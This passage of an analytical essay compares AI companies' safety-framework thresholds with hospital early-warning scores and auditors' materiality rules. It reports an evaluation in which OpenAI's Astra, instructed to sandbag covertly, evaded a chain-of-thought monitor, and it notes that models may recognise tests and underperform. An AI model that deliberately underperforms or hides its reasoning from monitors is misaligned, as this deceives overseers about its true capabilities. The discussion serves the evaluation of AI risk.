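Even with this evidence, the threshold's wording left some doubt about whether Astra met it. The threshold requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI's specialists tested two products. Irregular's testers saw Astra break into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of their hardest challenges. A company could have argued on these grounds that its model fell below the threshold, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

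That counts in favour of expert judgment, but the decision may have been easier because a Critical rating did not prevent the release. OpenAI announced the rating and its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient at the same time. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025, when activating its ASL-3 safeguards let it keep selling Claude Opus 4. The pressure Karnofsky described would be much stronger if a model reached Critical when adequate safeguards were still a year away, and OpenAI has not yet reported such a case.

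### Whether the halt took place

OpenAI paused certain training runs and activities that did not meet its new requirements, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It had already restarted the largest run by the time it formally designated Astra as Critical, so most of the response came before the designation that was supposed to trigger it.

A strict reader could object that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that the halt applies only to a model that has reached the Critical level, and that it had worked out suitable safeguards by the time it made this finding. The framework's wording seems to support OpenAI, but that reading lets the company influence whether a halt ever happens by choosing when to finish the assessment. Requiring a halt whenever OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level would close this gap but cause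 more false alarms.

Nobody outside OpenAI can compare Astra's safeguards with a Critical standard, because the published framework sets out security controls for High models only. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It then designated Astra as Critical two weeks after announcing the rewrite, and had apparently published no new version by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes how the company currently contains models during research, tests and monitors them during internal use, and protects them after release, but it does not set a standard for Critical models.

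The Astra case therefore gives mixed evidence about fixed responses. The Critical threshold probably helped slow a major product and justify expensive monitoring, because OpenAI cited it when announcing both. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face incident, which would have embarrassed the company into tighter security under any policy. The supposedly fixed part of the response also depended on a standard that OpenAI had not published.

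### How OpenAI rated Astra in biology

OpenAI's biology rating is closer to a signal panel with published cut-offs. For the High level, the company ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and problem-solving. It based each indicative threshold on the performance of human experts, usually the score that only about 20% of them beat. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound on its score by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

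| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of Astra's four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated Astra as High. Without OpenAI's adjustment for refusals, only two would be above. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. It needed 48 correct answers to reach the threshold, so it would have done so only if it would have answered at least ten of the refused questions correctly.

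However, OpenAI relied on judgment rather than a count of positive tests. It called the rating a precaution, noted that two of the three positive tests might be saturated, and left open the possibility that laboratory trials with novices would change its conclusion. Because missing a real danger could be much worse than raising a false alarm, two positive tests might well have been enough for the same rating. If OpenAI published a rule for combining the four results, outsiders could check that it treats the next model the same way.

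The tests for the Critical level are newer. OpenAI used to run three tests of biological design, and it began work on replacing two of them before it started testing Astra. The current four mostly test whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a harmless virus shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
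| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain viral proteins enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra crossed none of these thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it was below Critical. OpenAI acknowledges that setting a threshold is difficult for each of the three new tests. It set provisional ones using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the third test it also drew on a statistical baseline.

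A developer that replaces its tests while assessing a model may be suspected of looking for a better result. OpenAI dealt with this well by reporting results on the retired tests one last time. Astra was far below the old thresholds too, scoring 0% against 30% on one test and about 11% against 90% on the other, so the change did not affect the verdict. OpenAI also explained why it had lost confidence in the old tests. In one, some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test software. In the other, the reference answers were another model's predictions rather than laboratory results.

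### How OpenAI rated Astra in self-improvement

In the same system card, OpenAI rates Astra below High for AI self-improvement. It bases this rating on tests of five research tasks: finding bugs in its own past experiments, writing fast code for its own chips, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model with further training, and competing in data-science contests.

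The first test is the most informative about the threshold. It uses 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High, though it does not say what that threshold is. For the other four tests, OpenAI describes Astra's performance but reports no threshold in its discussion. It adds that one of them, speeding up the training of a small model on one chip, does not show that a model could plan and run the training of a frontier system.

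These proxy tests measure the threshold only indirectly. High means that the model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, so a direct test would measure how much more the researchers get done. A model could fail to fix a quarter of the bugs and still save a research team a great deal of time, or fix nearly all of them without speeding up the slowest part of the work. Anthropic tries to measure the overall pace of its research, which is closer to what matters, but changes in that pace are much harder to attribute to AI. The two companies' verdicts in autumn 2026 cannot be compared directly, because OpenAI's concerned what one model could do on set tasks and Anthropic's concerned the pace of research across a whole company.

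A rating below a threshold also depends on the model having shown its full ability. To test whether Astra could sandbag, OpenAI told it to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately failed, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

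This does not mean that Astra sandbagged, since it was following instructions in these tests. But it makes some of the three ratings less reliable than others. Sandbagging cannot explain the Critical rating for cybersecurity, because a model cannot fake a working attack. It could have contributed to the findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement. The framework's remedy is to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on capability. Counting refusals as correct answers is one simple bound, but it would not correct for deliberately wrong answers.

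### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind distinguishes more formally between a warning and a conclusion. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people and the acceleration of AI research. The company has also begun to address models that might undermine human control. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels.

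The company runs early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold below the critical level. The gap is a safety buffer that covers the time between rounds of testing. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff review the rest of the evidence and make what the company calls a holistic assessment.

According to Google DeepMind's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, the model solved nearly all the hard challenges in an older set of cyber tests and so crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It did not complete any of the challenges in a newer, harder set from beginning to end. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

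Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed the same alert threshold earlier in 2025. The company can't use an alert to distinguish between new models if they all set it off, so from then on the verdict depended on the harder tests and on how staff interpreted them. The arrangement can keep working if the company adds new alert thresholds once every new model crosses the old ones. Otherwise, the alerts become a formality and the verdict depends entirely on holistic assessment.

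Google DeepMind also uses judgment in deciding how to respond when a model reaches a critical level. The first version of its framework left safeguards to be decided case by case. Since February 2025 the company has recommended a level of security for each critical level, and it bases release decisions on a safety case that senior staff review. The recommended levels give its security teams more notice of what they will have to build than the first version did. But as the policies are written, a recommendation is less binding than OpenAI's instruction to halt.

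### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers' policies share many of the same elements. METR lists conditions for halting development, full elicitation of model capabilities and some form of oversight among the common ones, but notes that each policy takes a distinct approach.

Meta's February 2025 framework starts from outcomes. For each catastrophic scenario, it lists the capabilities an attacker would need from a model, and a model counts as enabling the scenario only if it has all of them. If a model would give significant help without fully enabling the scenario, Meta does not release it. If it would uniquely enable the scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. These responses are firm, but the word "uniquely" makes the highest threshold hard to reach, because a dangerous Meta model might not meet it if a competitor's model already offered the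 same help. This is a stronger form of the moving baseline problem.

Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, both also from February 2025, are more conventional. Microsoft first runs inexpensive benchmarks as leading indicators, then assesses any model that does well on them in more depth. If it rates the model High or Critical, the model needs further review and safeguards before release. Amazon sets a single critical threshold for each danger and commits not to release a model that has crossed one unless appropriate safeguards are in place. At both companies, people decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

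xAI's framework of August 2025 is the most numerical, and its numbers measure something different. xAI required that its deployed system answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and that it lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. Both are limits on how a finished product behaves, safeguards included, so they work like bright-line triggers for release. Outsiders could check them fairly easily. But a model could meet both limits however dangerous its underlying abilities were, and a skilled attacker who got past the refusals would have all of those abilities available. A low answer rate on a standard set of questions is weak evidence about what such an attacker could achieve.

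The table compares the policies' main choices about thresholds and judgment. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Trigger | Role of judgment | Fixed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels in three categories, with indicative scores for many tests | An advisory group weighs scores and expert tests, and management decides | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
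| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds, mostly in words | Staff decide whether a model has met a threshold and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Few: mainly to delay or match rivals' safety under two conditions that concern competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, with lower alert thresholds | Staff decide whether a model that set off an alert has reached the critical level | Closer assessment after an alert, then recommended security and a safety case before release |
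| Meta | The model has every capability that a catastrophic scenario requires | Experts decide how much the model would help and whether the help is unique | No release at the high level, and a stop to development at the critical level if Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| Microsoft | Risk levels in words, with benchmarks as leading indicators | Staff assess capability in depth and rate the risk | Further review and safeguards before release at High or Critical |
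| Amazon | One critical threshold in words for each danger | Staff decide whether the model has crossed it and which safeguards are appropriate | No release without appropriate safeguards |
| xAI | Numerical limits on the behaviour of the finished product | Staff choose the benchmarks and the limits | The product must stay within the limits |

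## What do hospital early-warning scores show?

Hospitals have had to choose between triggers and panels for decades. Unlike AI developers, they can usually check the results. Nurses record patients' vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, every few hours, and the hospital soon learns which patients got worse.

Some hospitals, especially in the United States and Australia, use bright-line triggers. They call an emergency team when any one vital sign crosses a limit, such as a pulse below 40 or above 120 beats a minute. Other hospitals use an aggregate score, giving each sign points for how abnormal it is and responding to the total. Under both systems, staff can also call for help because they are worried about a patient, whatever the numbers are.

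### How NEWS2 works

British hospitals mostly calculate early-warning scores by adding up points. Their standard chart comes from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which updates the College's 2012 score. Before 2012, hospitals used many different scores, so the same total could mean different things even between wards of the same hospital.

NEWS2 uses seven measurements.

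| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, or 25 or more |
| Oxygen in the blood | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, or 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, or 131 or more |
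| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or less than fully alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

Suppose a patient is fully alert (0 points) and breathing without extra oxygen (0), with a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute (2), blood oxygen of 95% (1), a blood pressure of 106 (1), a pulse of 96 (1) and a temperature of 38.3°C (1). The total is 6, although none of these values is alarming and none scores 3. If a nurse then gives the patient oxygen and blood oxygen rises to 97%, the total goes up to 7, because needing oxygen is itself a bad sign.

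The total determines how quickly someone must come, and with what skills.

| Score | How often staff measure | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Nobody beyond routine care |
| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse, who decides whether to do more |
| 3 for any one sign | At least hourly | The patient's medical team, who review and decide |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | A clinician or team skilled in acute illness, urgently |
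| 7 or more | Continuously | A team with critical-care skills, as an emergency |

A patient with a total of 6 therefore gets an urgent assessment, although a rule based on one extreme value would not flag the patient. A patient can even reach a total of 12, which indicates very high risk, without scoring 3 for any sign.

In NEWS2, a formula produces the score and the chart sets the response in advance, but that response is an examination by a person, who then chooses the treatment. Clinicians may also disagree with the score, though one clinician can only raise the alarm alone, not dismiss it. If they are more worried than the score suggests, they must call someone more senior. If they think the score exaggerates the danger, they must still refer the decision to someone more senior, and the College recommends recording any reason for not acting.

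The 2017 revision also fixed a flaw in the score that could encourage bad treatment. Some patients with chronic lung disease are safest with an oxygen level of 88–92%, and too much extra oxygen can harm them. On the old chart, such a patient at 90% on extra oxygen scored 5 for the two oxygen measurements. Turning up the oxygen to raise the level to 97% would have cut this to 2 while making the patient less safe. The College heard concerns that staff might do this to lower the score, so it added a separate scale for these patients, on which the same change raises the score from 2 to 5.

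### Totals against single limits

Neither design did well in early studies. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2008), in *A review, and performance evaluation, of single-parameter "track and trigger" systems*, tested 30 sets of single-sign rules on 9,987 sets of vital signs taken when patients were admitted to hospital. The most sensitive rule set flagged 52.8% of the patients who later died in hospital, and the least sensitive flagged 7.3%. For every rule set, about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients survived.

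The same group tested 33 points systems in *Review and performance evaluation of aggregate weighted 'track and trigger' systems* (2007). For each system, they measured the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The systems ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, and only 12 did reasonably well. Adding up several signs does not make a good predictor if the points are badly chosen.

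NEWS did better in *The ability of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to discriminate patients* (Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, 2013), which compared it with 33 other scores on 198,755 sets of measurements from 35,585 emergency admissions. For predicting death, cardiac arrest or unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours, NEWS achieved 0.87 on the same scale, while the others ranged from 0.74 to 0.83. For cardiac arrest alone, which sometimes comes without warning, NEWS reached only 0.72, and its lead over the best of the other scores was small enough to be due to chance.

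Even a good score raises many false alarms when serious events are rare. In that study, a serious event followed only 1.6% of the measurements. To catch about three-quarters of these, staff would have had to respond to about 17% of all measurements, or roughly 14 alerts for every one that preceded a serious event. To catch as many with the best rival score, they would have had to respond to about 22%.

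*A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components* (Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, 2016) compares the two designs most directly. It applied NEWS and 44 sets of single-sign rules to 2.2 million sets of measurements from about 104,000 admissions. At a cut-off of 7, NEWS caught 44.5% of serious events and raised no alarm in 97.4% of cases where no event followed. Some sets of single-sign rules caught more events, up to 71.2%, but all of those raised more false alarms. For each of the 44 sets, there was a NEWS cut-off that performed better. A hospital can also adjust the cut-off on a total score to match its staffing, while a set of single limits gives it only one balance between misses and false alarms unless it rewrites the limits.

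### What one extreme value adds

Hospitals can also combine a total score with a single-sign trigger. The original NEWS required an urgent response if either the total was at least 5 or any one sign scored 3. Its designers added the single-sign rule because they did not want staff to ignore an extreme value when the total was low.

In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) calculated the burden this rule would have placed on one English hospital over 488 days, using 942,887 sets of measurements.

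| Staff call a doctor when | Calls per day | Serious events with a call in the 24 hours before, per day |
|---|---|---|
| The total is 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 |
| The total is 5 or more, or any sign scores 3 | 307 | 3.08 |

The single-sign rule would have added 87 calls a day and caught one more serious event about every 11 days. That is nearly a thousand extra calls for each extra event, compared with about 74 calls per event when using the total score alone. A patient whose total of 3 came from one extreme sign had about a quarter of the risk of a patient with a total of 5.

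Jarvis and colleagues suggested that the limits for single signs were too mild, and that a more extreme value might justify a call by itself. In 2017 the College kept the rule but ranked it below a total score of 5. Among its reasons, it cited this study, which had counted the calls and the events.

The extra calls are sometimes more worthwhile. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* examined a similar rule for frail older patients. On a 24-bed ward, the rule would have caught about one more event every ten days in exchange for about 14 more alarms. That study counted several types of clinical event, and its patients were frailer. Whether such a rule is worthwhile thus depends on the patients and on what the hospital is trying to catch.

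### How far to trust the comparisons

The studies of 2013, 2015 and 2016 all used records from Portsmouth, where researchers had developed ViEWS, the score on which NEWS is based. They had adjusted ViEWS by trial and error to predict death within 24 hours as well as possible. The 2013 study tested NEWS on the same database, which gave it an advantage over the other scores. The hospital earned royalties from the software that recorded the measurements, and some of the researchers or their spouses owned shares in the company that sold it. The researchers disclosed these interests.

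In further support, a Finnish study led by Tirkkonen found that high NEWS totals were associated with serious events, while single-sign criteria were not. But *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (2020) reported much weaker results. Among patients without a suspected infection, NEWS scored 0.65 in California and 0.62 in Illinois at predicting death or transfer to intensive care. The Portsmouth studies used different outcomes, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much performance a score loses in a new setting, but it shows that NEWS does not always reach 0.87.

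Researchers at one American hospital dispute that totals have any advantage. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) report that their single-sign system outperforms NEWS because it reacts to milder abnormalities, covers more kinds of problem and brings help faster. They are evaluating a system they run, and a lower threshold will usually catch more patients but also produce more calls. Still, a hospital with enough staff to answer the calls might reasonably prefer it.

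On balance, the evidence favours total scores for predicting which patients will deteriorate, probably because serious illness tends to disturb several parts of the body at once. Anxiety may raise a healthy patient's pulse, but it is unlikely to lower their blood pressure and oxygen level too.

### Prediction is not benefit

A score may identify the right patients without helping them. The clearest example is a randomised trial of 19,116 patients in one American hospital by Bailey and colleagues (2013), which *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises. The alerts were good at picking out patients who would die or need intensive care, but patients were equally likely to have either outcome whether or not the system sent the alerts to the nurse in charge.

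The largest early test of single-sign triggers was the MERIT trial, which Hillman and colleagues published in 2005. They randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce an emergency team with fixed calling criteria or to carry on as before. Hospitals with the new team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. Their rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.9 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

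This is partly because staff often did not call. The team had visited only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Similarly, a smaller British audit in the proceedings of the *37th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2017) found that only 42% of patients who entered intensive care with a NEWS total of 7 or more had triggered an alert to the emergency team. The audit covered only 50 sets of notes, so the exact figure is not reliable. But both studies show that staff may treat a fixed response as optional.

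*Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025) reports that neither systematic reviews nor randomised trials had found a clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores. It argues that a score is useful only if it gives staff information that they do not already have and can act on. An accurate alert does not help if the nurse can already see that the patient is very ill.

Two more recent systems had better results, and both involved nurses' judgment. Escobar and colleagues reported in 2020 on 19 hospitals in northern California, where a computer model calculated each patient's risk. Specially trained nurses first reviewed its alerts remotely, then contacted the ward's rapid-response nurse when they thought it necessary. Patients who reached the alert threshold were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet switched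 the system on. The study was not randomised and could not separate the effect of the model from the effects of the screening and the organised response.

The CONCERN system used nurses' behaviour to estimate patients' risk. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more comments, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that colleagues rarely look at those comments. The system's designers trained a model to recognise such patterns in the records and show the resulting risk to the whole team. Rossetti and colleagues published a randomised trial of the system in 2025, covering 74 hospital units and more than 60,000 hospital stays. Patients on units with the system had about a 36% lower risk of death and went home sooner.

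Unplanned transfers to intensive care, however, rose by about 25%. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed such transfers among the bad outcomes the system was meant to reduce. Since deaths fell, the most likely explanation is that staff moved patients to intensive care in time to save them. The Portsmouth studies count these transfers as serious events, but here they were probably a success, and judging CONCERN by them alone would have made it look harmful.

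### Worry as an indicator

Other evidence suggests that clinicians' worry contains information the vital signs lack. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw et al., 2015) reviewed the research, identified 37 signs behind nurses' worry, and sorted them into ten groups. Nurses often described being worried before the vital signs changed. But the studies looked back at patients already known to have deteriorated, and nurses who remember worrying about them may have forgotten similar worries about patients who recovered.

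*The fifth vital sign* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) avoided that problem by recording nurses' worry in advance. Nurses on four American hospital units rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and again if it increased. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts, with 169 cases of deterioration, and found that worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

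A nurse's rating can be one of a formula's inputs, whereas Meehl's and Grove's reviews compared experts' judgments with those of formulas. The rating may also reflect things the chart does not record, such as a change in how the patient looks or talks. But nobody has defined worry precisely, so two nurses may use the same rating for different degrees of concern. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 articles on the subject in *When Nurses Worry* because the term's meaning was not always clear.

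An AI developer could collect similar ratings from the people who test its models. Before seeing the combined results, each tester would write down how worried they were and why. The developer could later compare those ratings with what the model did after release. This would take little effort, and it would record concerns that a committee's overall judgment might otherwise leave out.

### Weak studies and tired staff

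Many early-warning scores rest on poor research. In *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (2020), Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues examined 95 studies that developed or tested such scores and rated all of them at high risk of bias, including the 2013 comparison that favoured NEWS. Common faults included small samples, poor handling of missing measurements and incomplete descriptions of the patients.

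Most of the studies checked only whether sicker patients got higher scores. Of those that tested a score on new data, fewer than one in five checked its calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated score gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of dying, about ten of them will die. A score can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example by doubling everyone's risk. Points systems like NEWS have a more basic problem, since a total of 6 does not correspond to any stated probability. Deciding where to put a cut-off requires calibration, both in hospitals and in safety frameworks.

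An early-warning score can perform much worse in an independent test than its seller reported. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, sold a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well the model separated patients with sepsis from the rest. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested it independently at the University of Michigan's hospital and obtained 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Until outsiders tested it, the hundreds of hospitals using it had to rely largely on Epic's figures, as most readers of an AI developer's system card have to rely largely on the developer's.

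False alarms waste time, and staff who answer many of them may also respond more slowly to later alerts or stop responding, which doctors call alarm fatigue. An English hospital came close to this after adopting the original NEWS. In *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital* (2014), Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson report that the score flagged noticeably more patients for extra medical care, which the clinicians thought unwarranted, and that staff began to lose faith in it. When the three doctors rescored 46 high-risk patients with ViEWS, ten were no longer classed as high-risk, and the doctors had no concerns about any of those ten. The audit was small and relied on the doctors' own impressions.

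Alarm fatigue means that staff who get many false alarms start to miss real ones. Calculations that weigh the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed cases assume that people will respond to every alert in the same way. If they don't, lowering the cut-off for an alert can leave patients less safe. Google DeepMind's safety staff could face the same problem if every new model set off their alert for cyberattacks.

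### What carries over to AI

The clearest difference is that hospitals have many known outcomes to test a score against, while AI developers have almost none for AI-enabled catastrophes. In the 2013 study, a serious event followed 3,149 sets of measurements. Gerry and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome, and preferably more than 200, just to test an existing score on new data. Developers can copy NEWS2's points and cut-offs, but they can't show that six points mean more danger than three. They could still test their indicators against lesser harms that do occur, such as successful jailbreaks or agents that act without permission.

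Even hospitals find outcomes hard to interpret, because they treat the patients they are worried about. If a doctor sees a patient with one very abnormal sign and prevents a cardiac arrest, the records show the abnormal value with no arrest after it, which makes the sign look less dangerous than it was. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledged that this might have affected their results. Researchers can reduce the problem by randomising who gets the alert, as Bailey and Rossetti did. A company with a handful of frontier models cannot randomise its release decisions, but it could randomise smaller decisions, such as which monitoring alerts a person reviews.

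A total score is informative in medicine because illness disturbs several vital signs together, while harmless causes usually disturb one or two. An AI model's slightly raised scores on six biology quizzes are weaker evidence than slight abnormalities in six vital signs, because the quizzes tend to be wrong in the same way.

Patients also do not try to manipulate their scores, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and underperform, and its developer may benefit from a low result. The closest medical parallel is staff who try to improve the number instead of the patient's condition, which the College feared would happen with oxygen and which has happened with waiting-time targets in emergency departments.

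Finally, hospitals have more chances to correct a mistake. Nurses who miss a deteriorating patient at eight in the morning will measure again by noon, and an unnecessary call usually leads to a short visit from a doctor. A developer that wrongly clears a model and publishes its weights cannot take them back, and a false alarm may delay a product for months. This makes NEWS2 a better guide to alert thresholds than to rules about halting development.

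The lessons about how to respond to an alert depend less on these differences. A safety framework can require that somebody examine a model within a stated time after an alert, and the developer can record whether they did. It can also let one evaluator start a review but require a more senior person to stop it. A developer could set up both rules without any known catastrophe to learn from, and an auditor could check both from the company's records.

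## What do auditors' checklists and thresholds show?

Unlike patients, who have no reason to distort their vital signs, companies often have reason to distort their accounts. An auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The company pays the auditor's fee, and its managers prepare the accounts and supply most of the evidence. If profits look too low, the managers may lose their bonuses or the company may breach the terms of its loans, so managers may hold back awkward facts or argue with the auditor about how to treat a transaction.

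The effect of auditors' fees may depend on what they pay for. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of earnings management, the practice of steering reported profit towards a desired figure, at companies that paid their auditors more for other services, such as consulting. They found fewer signs at companies that paid more for the audit itself. These associations may not be causal, since companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ in other ways.

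### The 5% rule of thumb

Auditors look for material errors, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and don't insist on correcting every error. Many companies and auditors simplified this with a rule of thumb that an error under 5% was immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as theft by senior managers.

In 1998 Arthur Levitt, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, complained that companies were exploiting such rules. He said they deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then argued that the effect was too small to matter (quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*).

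The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a hypothetical company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%, or two cents a share. Management and the auditor do not correct the errors because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff accepted a percentage as a first step but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

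A small error can matter a great deal if it changes how the year looks. The imaginary company's two-cent error was 4% of its earnings, so it earned about 50 cents a share and reported 52. If analysts had forecast 51, the error would hide that the company missed their forecast. The staff list this among the circumstances that could make a small error material, along with an error that turns a loss into a profit, keeps the company within its loan terms, raises managers' pay or conceals something illegal. Errors also count both separately and together, so a company can't excuse a 9% overstatement by dividing it into three errors of 3%.

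The staff also treated a deliberate error as evidence that the error is material. Managers who deliberately overstate profit by just under a percentage threshold presumably believe that investors will care about the difference. The same reasoning could apply to a model that scores just below a cut-off after its developer has made several favourable choices about how to test it.

In 1980 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, refused to set a general formula for materiality because it thought no formula could cover everything an experienced person would consider. It knew of one study in which auditors' judgments of materiality varied, and of another suggesting that many auditors relied on a threshold of 5% to 10% of net income even without an official one.

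Replacing the 5% rule with judgment also created a new problem, because managers have used judgment to excuse large errors. The circumstances on the SEC staff's list are all reasons to treat a small error as serious. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied correspondence in which the SEC questioned companies about errors. In most cases, managers judged the error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. They usually admitted this. These cases are not typical, because the SEC is more likely to ask about large errors. But they show that experts who may look beyond a number can use that freedom to excuse a large error as well as to flag a small one. OpenAI's advisory group has the same freedom with its indicative thresholds.

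### Red flags for fraud

Auditors also look for warning signs of fraud, known as red flags. American auditors take many of theirs from Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99 (2002), which is unrelated to the SEC bulletin of the same number. Examples are management controlled by one person, pay tied to aggressive accounting, and heavy debt. No red flag is decisive and no formula combines them, so the red flags form a signal panel that relies on expert judgment. Audit firms often turn the list into a checklist so that auditors don't overlook a red flag.

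In 1989 Pincus tested a red-flag questionnaire by giving it to only some of the auditors in a study. *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision* (Hayes, 2006) reports that the auditors who had it gathered evidence more completely and more consistently. But *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* (Wood) reports that they rated the risk lower than the other auditors did in a case that involved fraud. In a case without fraud, the questionnaire made no significant difference.

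Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, had 69 auditors assess a real fraud case from the SEC's enforcement files. The study varied whether the auditors had a standard risk checklist and whether they had a standard programme of audit procedures. Those with the checklist rated the risk lower, and those with the standard programme planned less effective procedures for finding the fraud. Auditors who rated the risk higher were keener to consult a fraud specialist but did not plan better procedures themselves. A safety team could similarly recognise that a model is dangerous and still rely on its usual safeguards.

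Wood tested one explanation for these failures by asking 140 auditors, with about three years' experience on average, to rate the risk of fraud at an imaginary textbook publisher from 0 to 9. In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals, and the chief executive's family held four of the seven seats on the board. About half the auditors completed a checklist. About half also read irrelevant facts, for example that the company had cut one of its 11 holidays.

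| Average rating of fraud risk | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk company, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low-risk company, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |
| High-risk company, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High-risk company, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |

On average, the irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors with the checklist by 0.63 points and raised the ratings of auditors without it by 0.15. Wood suggests that a checklist gives auditors a picture of a typical fraudulent company, and they then take anything outside that picture as reassuring. Pages of unremarkable results in a long system card might similarly make a few alarming ones seem less serious.

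However, the same figures can be read more favourably to checklists, because the main purpose of a panel is to separate dangerous cases from safe ones. Auditors with the checklist rated the high-risk company about 1.6 points above the low-risk one, compared with about 0.8 points for the others. With 15 to 20 auditors in each group, this difference could be due to chance. If a checklist lowers every rating equally, a firm can correct for this by lowering its cut-off. Pincus's result is more worrying because the questionnaire lowered the ratings only where there was fraud.

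### Tools that combine the signals

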